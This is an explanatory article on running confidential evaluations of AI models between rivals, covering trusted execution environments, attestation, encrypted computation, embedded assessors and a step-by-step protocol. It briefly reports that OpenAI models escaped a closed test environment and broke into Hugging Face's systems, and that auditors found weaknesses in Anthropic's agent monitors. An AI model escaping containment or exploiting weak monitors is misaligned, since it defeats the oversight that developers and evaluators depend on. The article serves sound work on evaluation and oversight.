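# Confidential AI model evaluation between rivals using trusted execution environments

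## The two secrets in a model evaluation, and how enclaves protect them

In a confidential model evaluation, an outside party tests an AI model without seeing its inner workings, and the developer never sees the test. This depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a part of a processor or a whole virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts and closes to the machine's operator. Both sides load their secrets into the enclave, which runs the test and outputs the kind of result they agreed on beforehand. Since a 2026 pilot with one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, people in the field have called this a double-blind evaluation.

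The developer, or model owner, wants to protect the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its answers. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The evaluator wants to protect its test questions and the code that scores the answers. But running the test requires the questions and the weights to be on the same machine, which ordinarily belongs to one of the two parties.

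In most outside testing, the evaluator sends its questions through the application programming interface (API), the online channel that paying customers also use, so the developer's servers receive every question in readable form. Alternatively, the developer can hand over the model's weights, but then the evaluator has a complete copy of the product. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as the trade-off that high-stakes outside evaluations have historically required. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) secret.

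### What a leaked test costs the evaluator

A test measures a model's ability only if the questions were not in its training data. Developers train on web-scale text, and a question sent to their servers can end up in later training data, by design or by accident. This problem, called benchmark contamination, seems to be common. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of it in roughly half of 31 models.

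In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training dozens of small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million weights each. To the web text used for training, they added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the maximum. They fell back to nearly zero when the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and also when they kept the wording but changed the numbers. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to slightly different questions.

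Ten copies look harmless on that count, but a finer measure picks up a single one. The measure is loss, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the text of the correct solution. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computation spent on training, R is the number of leaked copies, C₀ and α are fitted constants for each R, and E is the loss that would remain however much computation one spent. For clean training data E came out at 3.594, and for 316 copies at 0.0347. After a single leaked copy, almost all the models already had a lower loss on the test than the floor for clean data. If the fitted curve holds at every scale, one copy bought more than unlimited computation could.

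These models are hundreds to thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and the team trained only one per setting, so the threshold of 100 copies should not be applied to commercial systems. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but further training on fresh text reduced the gain, and adding randomness to word choice cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. An evaluator can conclude that a memorised score looks the same as an earned one until somebody rewrites the questions, and the rewritten questions must then be kept secret too.

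Besides the risk of contamination, a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may itself contain dangerous information. Keeping the testing method secret can also matter as much as protecting the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) makes the comparison with Volkswagen, whose software recognised the US emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and cut the emission controls whenever the car was not under test. An AI developer would not need detection software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

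The stakes are higher still between states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that evaluation methods are closely tied to elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A government that shows a rival how it tests for weapons knowledge may also teach that rival to get more out of its own models and reveal some of the specialist knowledge behind the questions.

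### What the model owner would give away

An owner cannot recall copied weights, and whoever holds them can run the model without the owner's safeguards. The weights also come with the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) and usually with the inference code that runs the model efficiently. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a competitor could also immediately use training methods and sampling procedures (techniques for spending extra computation on an answer).

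Smaller concessions also leak information about the model. Evaluators often ask for log-probabilities, the model's numerical confidence in each possible next word, because these make results more precise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator can use the same numbers to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. They also worry that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. So developers often give outside evaluators only black-box access, which lets them send queries and read the outputs, for days rather than weeks.

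### Two rivals test each other, 2025

Competitors want to test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the findings in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini at the same time, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its models so that the other could run its tests.

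No weights changed hands, and OpenAI ran all of its Claude tests over a public API, so the model owners' weights were protected but the evaluators' test questions were not. In one test, OpenAI took conversations in which human testers had talked its own models out of their instructions and replayed them word for word to Claude. This sent a collection of attacks developed against OpenAI's products to a competitor's servers. Neither company has reported any misuse of the other's questions, and OpenAI printed several of its test prompts in its report, so it evidently did not think all of them needed to be secret. An evaluator testing for bioweapons knowledge would have to guard its questions more carefully.

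The evaluators also depended on the owners for access. They tested only released models and could not independently confirm which version was answering. Anthropic said it left out o3-pro because the model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports" (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). OpenAI warned against exact comparisons between the companies' models, partly because each company had different access to its own systems than to the other's.

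### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation cannot work well until both sides have privacy, and that existing practice neglects the evaluator's. In their definition, P_M is the set of information the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the set the evaluator requires from the owner. Similarly, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P_M overlaps with R_E or P_E overlaps with R_M. If both pairs overlap, the problem is mutual.

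The first overlap arises because evaluators want to examine weights, training data and architecture. The second is less direct. A model owner needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and guarding its access properly. The simplest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, but this reveals the test questions, which the owner doesn't otherwise need to see.

Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of a customer's queries. This helps only as far as the evaluator believes it, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, acted on the same doubt when they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one.

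The main objection is that keeping a test secret from the developer makes the test worse, because the people who built a model know best how to probe it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic, which concluded after an early audit by the group now called METR that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. They reply that a developer can share its knowledge of the model without seeing the test, and that independence is worth some rediscovery. This reply is convincing for a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, but weaker for open-ended probing, where the evaluator decides what to try next from what it has just seen and advice from someone who knows the model could save weeks.

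By this definition, an enclave can help when the evaluator needs a number computed from the weights, because it can compute the number and keep the weights hidden. It cannot remove the conflict when a person has to look at the training data and form a judgement.

### What an enclave is made of

Suppose the 2025 exercise took place again, with OpenAI testing a Claude model inside an enclave on a commercial cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties to such a computation: the model owner, the data owner and the provider of the machines. The chipmaker counts as a fourth, because the other three rely on its keys.

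| Role | In this example | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Anthropic | Weights, architecture, inference code |
| Evaluator | OpenAI | Test questions, scoring code |
| Host | A cloud company | The machine and administrative control of it |
| Chip maker | Intel or AMD for the processor, Nvidia for the graphics processor | The keys that vouch for genuine chips |

The machine must decrypt the weights and the questions to run the evaluation, because methods of computing on encrypted data, such as homomorphic encryption, are still far too slow for large models. An enclave keeps the decrypted data in parts of the machine that the host cannot access.

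An enclave protects the data inside it mainly through memory encryption. When the enclave starts, the processor generates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt whatever the enclave writes to main memory. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops. An engineer at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The processor also disables the debugging tools that an operator could otherwise use to follow a program step by step.

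A **confidential virtual machine** applies this protection to an entire virtual computer, including its operating system and programs. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Cloud hosts use software called a hypervisor to run many customers' virtual machines on one physical machine. The hypervisor can ordinarily read all of their memory, but it never has the key to a confidential virtual machine's memory.

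Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips, so the protection must cover them too. A **confidential GPU**, such as Nvidia's H100 in its confidential mode, keeps the readable data in its own closed memory. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU, as well as the links between GPUs when several share the work.

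Enclaves would be of little use if Anthropic and OpenAI could not tell a real one from an ordinary server. Two cryptographic tools let them check. A **hash** is a short, fixed-length string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

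Remote attestation combines these tools. As the enclave loads its software, the hardware records a hash of it, called the measurement, and signs a report containing that hash. Anthropic and OpenAI each compare the measurement with the reference value, which is the hash the agreed software should produce, and send their secrets only if the two match. A match shows which software started, but Bicakci (2026) stresses in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that it cannot show whether the evaluation was a good one.

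The enclave described so far protects a customer from the host. Trask and colleagues extend this protection to two customers who distrust each other, using an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One millionaire starts an enclave with a short, public program that accepts two balances, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the enclave's measurement against the program they have read, then send their balances. A model evaluation follows the same plan, with weights and questions in place of balances. It is harder in one respect, because the inference code and the scoring code may also be secret, so neither side can read everything that will run.

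### The conditions on the guarantee

Every step above assumes that the chip maker is honest. If the maker certified a false key, the host could pass off an ordinary server as an enclave, and the signature would prove nothing. Trask and colleagues therefore promise protection unless the host and the chip maker collude. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the commercial cloud versions as essentially joint products of hardware vendors and cloud operators. That arrangement may be acceptable to two American companies but not to a foreign government.

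The hardware also has to withstand attack, including by a host that has the machine on its own premises. The software has to be sound, because attestation shows only which program is running, and that program could still have a remote login open or copy the questions to an outside address. And the parties have to restrict all output, including logs and error messages, because a full transcript sent to the model owner would disclose the test just as an API does.

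The guarantee therefore depends on an honest chip maker, unbroken hardware, sound loaded software, and an output limited to what both sides agreed. With these in place, the host learns neither secret, and the evaluator learns nothing about the weights, nor the model owner about the questions, beyond what the agreed result reveals.

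## Choosing between enclaves, encrypted computation and trusted people

Parties who do not want to depend on a chip maker have two alternatives to an enclave. They can compute on encrypted data, but this is currently hundreds to thousands of times slower than ordinary computation, so whether it is feasible depends largely on the size of the model. Or the developer can let the evaluator's staff work in its offices under contract, if the relationship between the parties allows it.

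### Five trust settings

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source platform for testing models on private benchmarks and sorts the possible arrangements by whom the parties must trust. If they trust the model owner, the evaluator can send its questions through the API and rely on the owner not to train on them. If they trust the evaluator, it can run the model itself, which suits models with openly published weights. They can also send the model and the benchmark to a third party, who can then read both. An enclave replaces that third party with a machine. With secure multiparty computation, each side keeps its secret on its own machine, and the two machines exchange scrambled messages to compute the result.

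The platform supports all five, and Rajore and colleagues timed the last three on H100 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. For one model, Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, a test question of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) took 0.0530 seconds on a third party's ordinary machine, 0.0535 seconds in an enclave and 12.27 seconds under multiparty computation. At those speeds, the full set of 5,153 questions would take under five minutes in the enclave and about 17.5 hours under multiparty computation. The enclave needed a single 25.5 GB upload of the model and the test, while the two machines running the cryptographic protocol would have exchanged about 199,000 GB.

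An enclave can also hide the model's architecture, which matters to a developer who regards it as a trade secret. Multiparty protocols assume that both sides know the architecture, and they keep only the model's weights secret.

### One layer under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption, which the TRUCE platform does not offer, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The evaluator encrypts its questions with its own key and sends them to the model owner. The owner runs the model on the encrypted questions without sharing the weights and returns encrypted answers, which the evaluator decrypts and scores with code it never shares. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this confidentiality is mathematical and requires no trust in hardware or software.

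Work on language models mostly uses CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into the slots of one ciphertext (an encrypted block). It offers three operations: adding slot by slot, multiplying slot by slot, and rotating the slots. A ciphertext has a limited number of levels, and each multiplication uses one up. When none are left, the server has to restore them with a slow operation called bootstrapping. In the configuration used in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a ciphertext has 13 usable levels after bootstrapping. One bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

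Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, describe how the server takes encrypted lists through one layer:

1. It normalises the list, which normally means dividing by the root mean square of the numbers. CKKS has no division or square root, so the server evaluates a polynomial that approximates 1/√x over the range it expects.
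2. It multiplies the list by three weight matrices to get a "query", a "key" and a "value" for each token. The owner's weights are not encrypted, so this only multiplies ciphertexts by known numbers.
3. It multiplies queries by keys, both of them encrypted, to score how relevant each earlier token is.
4. It applies softmax, which turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. This requires exponentials and a division, so it needs more polynomials.
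5. It uses the proportions to combine the values and multiplies the result by another weight matrix.
6. It normalises again, expands the list to 14,336 numbers with two more matrices, applies a curve called SiLU (again as a polynomial), and shrinks the list back to 4,096 numbers.

The matrix products in steps 2, 5 and 6 reduce to the three permitted operations. For a square matrix A and an encrypted list x,

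Ax = Σₖ Dₖ(A) ⊙ ρᵏ(x)

where Dₖ(A) is the k-th diagonal of the matrix, wrapping around at the edge, ρᵏ rotates the list by k places, and ⊙ multiplies slot by slot. All these multiplications happen side by side, so a product of any size can use as little as one level.

Softmax cannot be done side by side in this way. A polynomial that follows an exponential closely over a wide range needs a high degree, so Fan and colleagues divide the scores by a power of two, approximate the exponential over the resulting narrow range, and then undo the division with repeated use of the identity

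softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

Each round needs squarings and another approximate division, one after the other, and the levels run out quickly.

In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), one layer of Llama-3-8B took 3.02 seconds per generated token on an A100 GPU. Bootstrapping took 1.78 seconds of that, the matrix products 0.82 seconds and the polynomials 0.05 seconds. The non-linear steps are therefore slow mainly because they use up levels that the server must then restore by bootstrapping.

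Matrix products are fast only if the software handles the weights well. When Fan and colleagues ran a 128-token prompt with a method designed for smaller models, matrix products took 44.8 of the 59.2 seconds that a layer needed. Almost two-thirds of the matrix time was spent converting weights into the format that CKKS requires. Storing the converted weights is also hard, because Llama-3-8B's weights take up 112 terabytes in that format. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to just under one terabyte. *MOAI* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, with about 18 seconds per layer for the feed-forward matrix products of step 6 and less than one second for SiLU.

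These systems also assume that the owner is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can, and a rival might not follow it. Homomorphic encryption does not prove that the server did the right computation, as Jayashankar and colleagues acknowledge, so an owner who wanted to hide a dangerous ability could run a weaker model on the encrypted questions. The evaluator also receives every answer in full and could use them to learn about the model, whereas an enclave can be programmed to release only a score.

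### The same layer under multiparty computation

Multiparty computation splits every secret number into two shares. To split x, its holder picks a random number x₀, keeps it, and sends x₁ = x − x₀ to the other party. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so each share looks random by itself. The model owner splits its weights this way, and the evaluator does the same with its questions.

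Adding shared numbers takes no communication, because each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying x by y uses up a triple of random numbers prepared in advance, a, b and c, where c = ab and each party holds only shares of them. The parties tell each other d = x − a and e = y − b, which reveals nothing because a and b are random. They can then calculate their shares of

xy = c + db + ea + de

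The same formula works for whole matrices, which keeps the communication needed for matrix products fairly low. When Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt, one product in step 6 multiplies a 128 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix. That takes 7.5 billion multiplications, but the masked matrices that the parties exchange contain only 59 million numbers.

The parties then have to apply SiLU to each of 1.8 million numbers separately. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how recent protocols do this. A dealer chooses a random mask r for each number x and gives each party a key. The parties reveal x + r to each other, and each applies its key to that sum to get a share of the answer. This takes just one exchange of messages, but each key works only once, because reusing a mask would reveal the difference between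 two secret inputs. A single query to Llama-2-7B uses up 256 GB of one-time material, and over 90% of that is keys of this kind.

Communication therefore accounts for much of the running time. In the test by Rajore and colleagues, each question to Llama-2-7B required about 39 GB of traffic. Their 24-gigabit link would need roughly 13 seconds to carry this, about as long as the whole computation took. Newer software has reduced the load only moderately. According to *FuseFSS* (2026), one pass through BERT-large, a language model with about 340 million weights, requires 3.0 seconds, 2.4 GB of traffic and 37 GB of keys.

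Sigma, the system that Rajore and colleagues timed, requires some trust, although they present this setting as one in which nobody has to trust anybody. Xue and colleagues note that Sigma gets its keys from a trusted dealer and assumes that both parties run the agreed code. A dealer who colluded with one party could unmask the other's secrets. Protocols that catch cheaters exist, but they are slower. Xue and colleagues estimate that one query to BERT-Base, a smaller relative of BERT-large, would take 43.9 seconds, including 37.6 seconds to distribute the keys.

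### How long an encrypted test would take

Encrypted computation takes time both to read a prompt and to write an answer, but a multiple-choice test needs little more than the reading, because the model's first token can be the answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically divides the encrypted work among several GPUs. With eight GPUs, it read a 128-token prompt in 21.6 seconds, slightly longer than the 20 seconds reported for Sylph, a system with a specialised multi-GPU design. Jayashankar and colleagues had needed 43 seconds for a prompt of the same length on eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Without encryption, a single B200 reads such a prompt in 0.02 seconds.

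*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest time per token for generating text, but with only the last 128 tokens of a prompt of up to 4,096 encrypted. An evaluator could use this method if its questions had a long public introduction followed by a short secret part. Most tests of multiparty systems stop at models the size of BERT. *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies PUMA, which splits the work among three parties, as the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion weights.

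| Method | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | One H100 | 0.054 s per 100-token question |
| Multiparty (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | Two H100s | 12.3 s per 100-token question |
| Multiparty, PUMA (*From Models to Services*) | 7 billion weights | Three parties' machines | About 5 min per generated token |
| Homomorphic (You and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s per 128-token prompt |
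| Homomorphic (Park and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s per generated token |
| Homomorphic (Yu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 97 s per generated token |
| Homomorphic (Kanpak and Unat) | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 544 s per generated token |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Yu and colleagues timed the parts of the model separately and added them up. Kanpak and Unat used a far smaller model but ran the complete loop, in which the server picks each new token under encryption and feeds it back into the model. An evaluator could avoid that loop by staying online, decrypting each token and sending it back, but in Kanpak and Unat's tests this would have saved only 2.2% of the server's time.

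Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and each answer runs to 500 tokens. At 97 seconds per token, one GPU would need about a year and a half to test a model with 8 billion weights. A hundred GPUs would finish in under six days, which a determined evaluator might accept, but the leading models are at least tens of times larger. For Llama-3-70B, Kanpak and Unat calculate 15,668 bootstraps per token even with all their optimisations, or about 1.6 hours on one GPU before counting any other work. Encrypted testing of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is therefore not feasible for now, though recent progress has been fast enough that this may change before long.

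### Why zero-knowledge proofs do not hide the questions

A zero-knowledge proof could stop the model owner from secretly substituting a weaker model. The proof is a short piece of data showing that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. The owner would first publish a commitment to the model's weights. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box, because it hides its contents and the owner cannot change them later. The evaluator would then send a question, and the owner would return the answer with a proof that the committed weights produce it.

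To make a zero-knowledge proof, the owner has to run the model on the evaluator's questions, so it must be able to read them. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof hides the secret inputs from whoever checks it, in this case the evaluator. The evaluator doesn't see the weights, but the owner sees the questions just as it would if they were sent through an API. If the evaluator made the proof instead, it would need the weights. The proof also can't show that the committed weights belong to the model the owner actually sells.

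Proofs can still help keep the evaluator honest. A model owner may worry that a secret test is full of faulty questions. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the evaluator commit to every question before an auditor opens 100 of them at random. If fewer than 95% of the questions were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass is below 0.6%. The evaluator would then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the same test the auditor had sampled. This proof is unnecessary inside an enclave, because the program can open the commitments and check the questions directly.

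### Cryptography with help from trusted hardware

One-time keys account for so much of the time and data traffic in multiparty computation that some engineers want trusted hardware to produce them. Xue and colleagues describe a design, DFA, in which a small protected module next to each GPU generates keys and uses them immediately. This cuts a BERT-Base query from 18.8 seconds to 1.42 seconds and the key traffic from 17.1 GB to 0.1 GB, provided that both parties follow the protocol. Their own extension, VIGOR-DFA, also detects a host that tampers with the data and takes about 3.8 seconds, an estimate from a performance model rather than a finished chip.

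However, the modules have access to the secrets. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that, in the main version of their design, secret sharing of functions adds no formal confidentiality over having the module do the calculation directly, which was even very slightly faster in their model. The parties would therefore have to trust whoever made the modules, much as they would with an enclave. But the whole unit would take up only 0.046% of the area of an A100 chip, so two suspicious parties might find it easier to inspect than an entire processor.

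Another kind of hybrid divides the model. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps the most sensitive parts of the computation in an enclave on the processor and runs the rest on an ordinary GPU. This takes about twice as long as using the GPU alone, but less than a quarter of the time needed to run everything in the enclave. In Rajore and colleagues' test, a confidential GPU added about 1% overhead for Llama-2-7B, so splitting the model makes sense mainly on machines without a confidential GPU.

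### People inside the company

All of these methods depend on questions that somebody wrote in advance. A person inside the company can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for an arrangement in which independent evaluators get roughly the access an employee has to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

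The first took place in March 2026, when one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They had less freedom there. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

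Longer arrangements followed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

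An enclave test could not have found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, because they were in the company's systems rather than in a model's answers. Assessors can check whether anyone reads a monitor's alarms, what an internal agent has permission to do, and whether a model behaved differently earlier in training. They can also interview staff and follow up surprising answers the same day. These checks and interviews are more useful than another benchmark score for judging whether a developer is managing its risks well.

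However, it does little to protect the evaluator's secrets, because the developer can record any questions that assessors run on its machines. The developer also takes a risk, because assessors in its offices will come across sensitive information by accident. Charnock and colleagues recommend supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take offsite, vetting them, and imposing a waiting period before they join a competitor. These measures all depend on a contract that both sides can enforce.

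Rival states have no common court to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and a government could reasonably suspect that the other side's assessors also worked for its intelligence services. Assessors would remember any training methods they saw. The visiting state would also worry that the host could learn what its experts look for by watching them work. States do accept foreign inspectors in some fields, and Charnock and colleagues cite international nuclear safeguards as a precedent. But nuclear inspectors can do much of their work by measuring material and checking seals, whereas an AI assessor is useful only with broad access to how the developer works. A state might agree to inspectors who only check the hardware and watch an enclave test being set up.

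### Matching the method to the case

For a small classifier, cryptography is already practical. Rajore and colleagues used multiparty computation to test BERT-Base on 1,821 sentences at 1.3 seconds each, so the whole test would take about 40 minutes. Homomorphic encryption is slower, taking 15 seconds per input on one H100 according to You and colleagues, but it needs no key dealer and very little network traffic. Either method is reasonable if the parties would rather wait than trust a chip maker.

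For a frontier model, the enclave is the only one of these technical methods that can protect both sides' secrets at a tolerable speed. A domestic institute can combine it with embedded assessors, since the institute and the developer answer to the same courts. A rival state probably can't, and it also has the most reason to worry that the chip maker or the host might break the enclave. Encrypted computation would remove that worry, but it can't yet handle a frontier model.

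| Case | Best choice | Whom the parties must trust | Main cost | What remains exposed or unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | Multiparty computation, or homomorphic encryption if there is no acceptable key dealer | Each other to follow the protocol, plus the dealer if there is one | Seconds per question, and heavy traffic for multiparty computation | The architecture; a cheating owner could falsify the result unless the protocol guards against it |
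| Frontier model, domestic institute | Enclave for the secret questions, embedded assessors for the company's practices | Chip maker and host not to collude; assessors and developer to keep their contract | A small slowdown, plus months of expert time | Sensitive information that assessors meet by accident |
| Frontier model, rival state | Enclave for a narrow test, on hardware that both states have agreed to accept | Chip maker and host, unless both states can inspect the hardware | Long negotiation over hardware and site | The developer's internal practices, which the test does not reach |

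## Designing the evaluation protocol

An enclave protects whatever program it runs, including one that copies the weights to a rival. The owner and the evaluator therefore need a protocol that settles which programs will run, who approves them and which outputs may leave the enclave. It has to work even if either party or the host tries to cheat.

### The procedure in nine steps

The order below largely follows the one Trask and colleagues used for the Gemini pilot, but adds commitments before the run and checks when the files are loaded.

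1. The parties agree on the question and the permitted output. They write down the model version, the test, the scoring rule, the number of runs and exactly what will leave the enclave, such as one score per category. Either side might later prefer a different test or scoring rule, so each publishes a commitment to its own files before the run. This is a hash of the file together with a long random number, which prevents anyone from confirming a guess at the contents. PySyft, the open-source software behind the pilot, can attach terms like these to the code itself, as input and output policies described in OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, part of its developer's documentation.
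2. They build the enclave image, the complete package of operating system and programs that the machine will load. Whoever builds it could hide a back door in it. Both sides therefore read the source code, build the image separately and check that they get the same hash, which becomes the reference value.
3. One party starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. It could load a different image, but the next step would reveal that. The only special power it gains is that it can switch the machine off.
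4. Both sides verify the enclave. Each sends a fresh random number and checks that the signed attestation report contains both this number and the reference value. Without the number, the host could replay an old report from an honest enclave. Neither side has to rely on the other's check.
5. Each side releases its decryption key, the owner for the weights and the evaluator for the test. The host could show them a genuine report from one machine and collect the keys on another. To prevent this, the enclave includes a newly made public key in its report, and both sides encrypt to that key.
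6. The enclave loads the weights and the test. The owner could supply a weaker model, or the evaluator a different test, so the enclave compares both files with the commitments from step 1 and stops if they don't match.
7. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area with no network connection. Code from either side could otherwise send data out or tamper with the program that records the hashes.
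8. The enclave signs the result together with the hashes of everything that produced it. If anyone changes the score on its way out, the signature no longer fits.
9. The enclave deletes its keys and shuts down. The host may have kept copies of the encrypted files, but they are useless without the keys. Nobody outside can watch the deletion, so both sides depend on the hardware and on the shutdown code they inspected in step 2.

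These steps can't show that the model committed to in step 1 is the one the owner sells. They also work only if both sides can read all the code and whoever controls the power switch lets the run finish.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) turns most of this procedure into a precise protocol and presents a prototype. In its notation, M is the model, AC is the audit code, AD is the audit data and R is the result. M_q is a quantized version of the model, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits to save memory. L is a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but cannot delete from without being noticed.

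When the enclave starts, it makes a fresh pair of keys and requests an attestation that includes the public one:

(pk, sk) ← KEM.KeyGen()

A = ({pk}, PCR, σ) ← Attest({pk})

Here PCR stands for the measurements of the loaded software, and σ is a signature made with the chip maker's key. The secret key sk never leaves the enclave. The model owner checks A, then generates a random key k₁ and a locked copy of it, c₁, which only sk can open. It encrypts the model with k₁ and uploads both parts:

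(k₁, c₁) ← KEM.Encapsulate(pk)

c_M ← AEAD.Encrypt(k₁, M_q)

The enclave recovers k₁ from c₁ and decrypts the model. If anyone altered the upload in transit, decryption fails. The evaluator uploads AC and AD the same way under its own key, k₂. Because every enclave makes new keys when it starts, the host can't record these uploads and load them into a second enclave later.

The enclave then creates a sandbox, runs the audit code on the model, and obtains a single combined result, R. It hashes the model and the audit files, produces a final attestation, publishes it with R in the log, and shuts down.

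Anyone who implements the protocol should correct a gap in the printed version. Schnabl and colleagues explain that the final attestation links the model and the audit to the result. But their pseudocode is

Attest({h_M, h_AC+AD})

which covers only the two hashes, and it publishes R separately. Someone who changed a failing score to a passing one would leave a valid signature in place. The attestation should also cover a hash of R, the parties' random numbers and a run number. The pseudocode also tries to open the evaluator's upload with the owner's c₁, evidently a misprint for c₂. Schnabl and colleagues deliberately leave out protection against replayed messages, which they say a real system would need.

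Bicakci's design for grant evaluation keeps a fuller record. Using a key it generates for that session, the enclave signs the output, hashes of the input and output, the measurement, the attestation report and a timestamp from an outside authority. The approved hashes of the model, scoring rubric and prompt go into a public log when the agency adopts its policy, so the agency can't redefine the correct configuration later.

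The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. This test is good evidence that the steps work together, but the weights and benchmarks were already public, so nobody had much reason to attack the prototype.

### Who releases the weights

In Attestable Audits, the owner checks the enclave and then sends the model. If the model is very large, the owner can more easily upload the encrypted weights in advance and release only a short key once the enclave has passed its checks. A program called a key broker can release the key automatically, following a written policy.

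OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for such policies in September 2026. A Weight Custody Manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements that may unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the broker both sign it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The enclave requests a single-use challenge from the broker and returns an attestation containing the challenge, the enclave's measurement and a new transport key. The broker checks the signatures, freshness and any revocations, then encrypts the weight key so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

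OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it uses made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 test cases also skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Owners should therefore repeat the test on the machines they plan to use.

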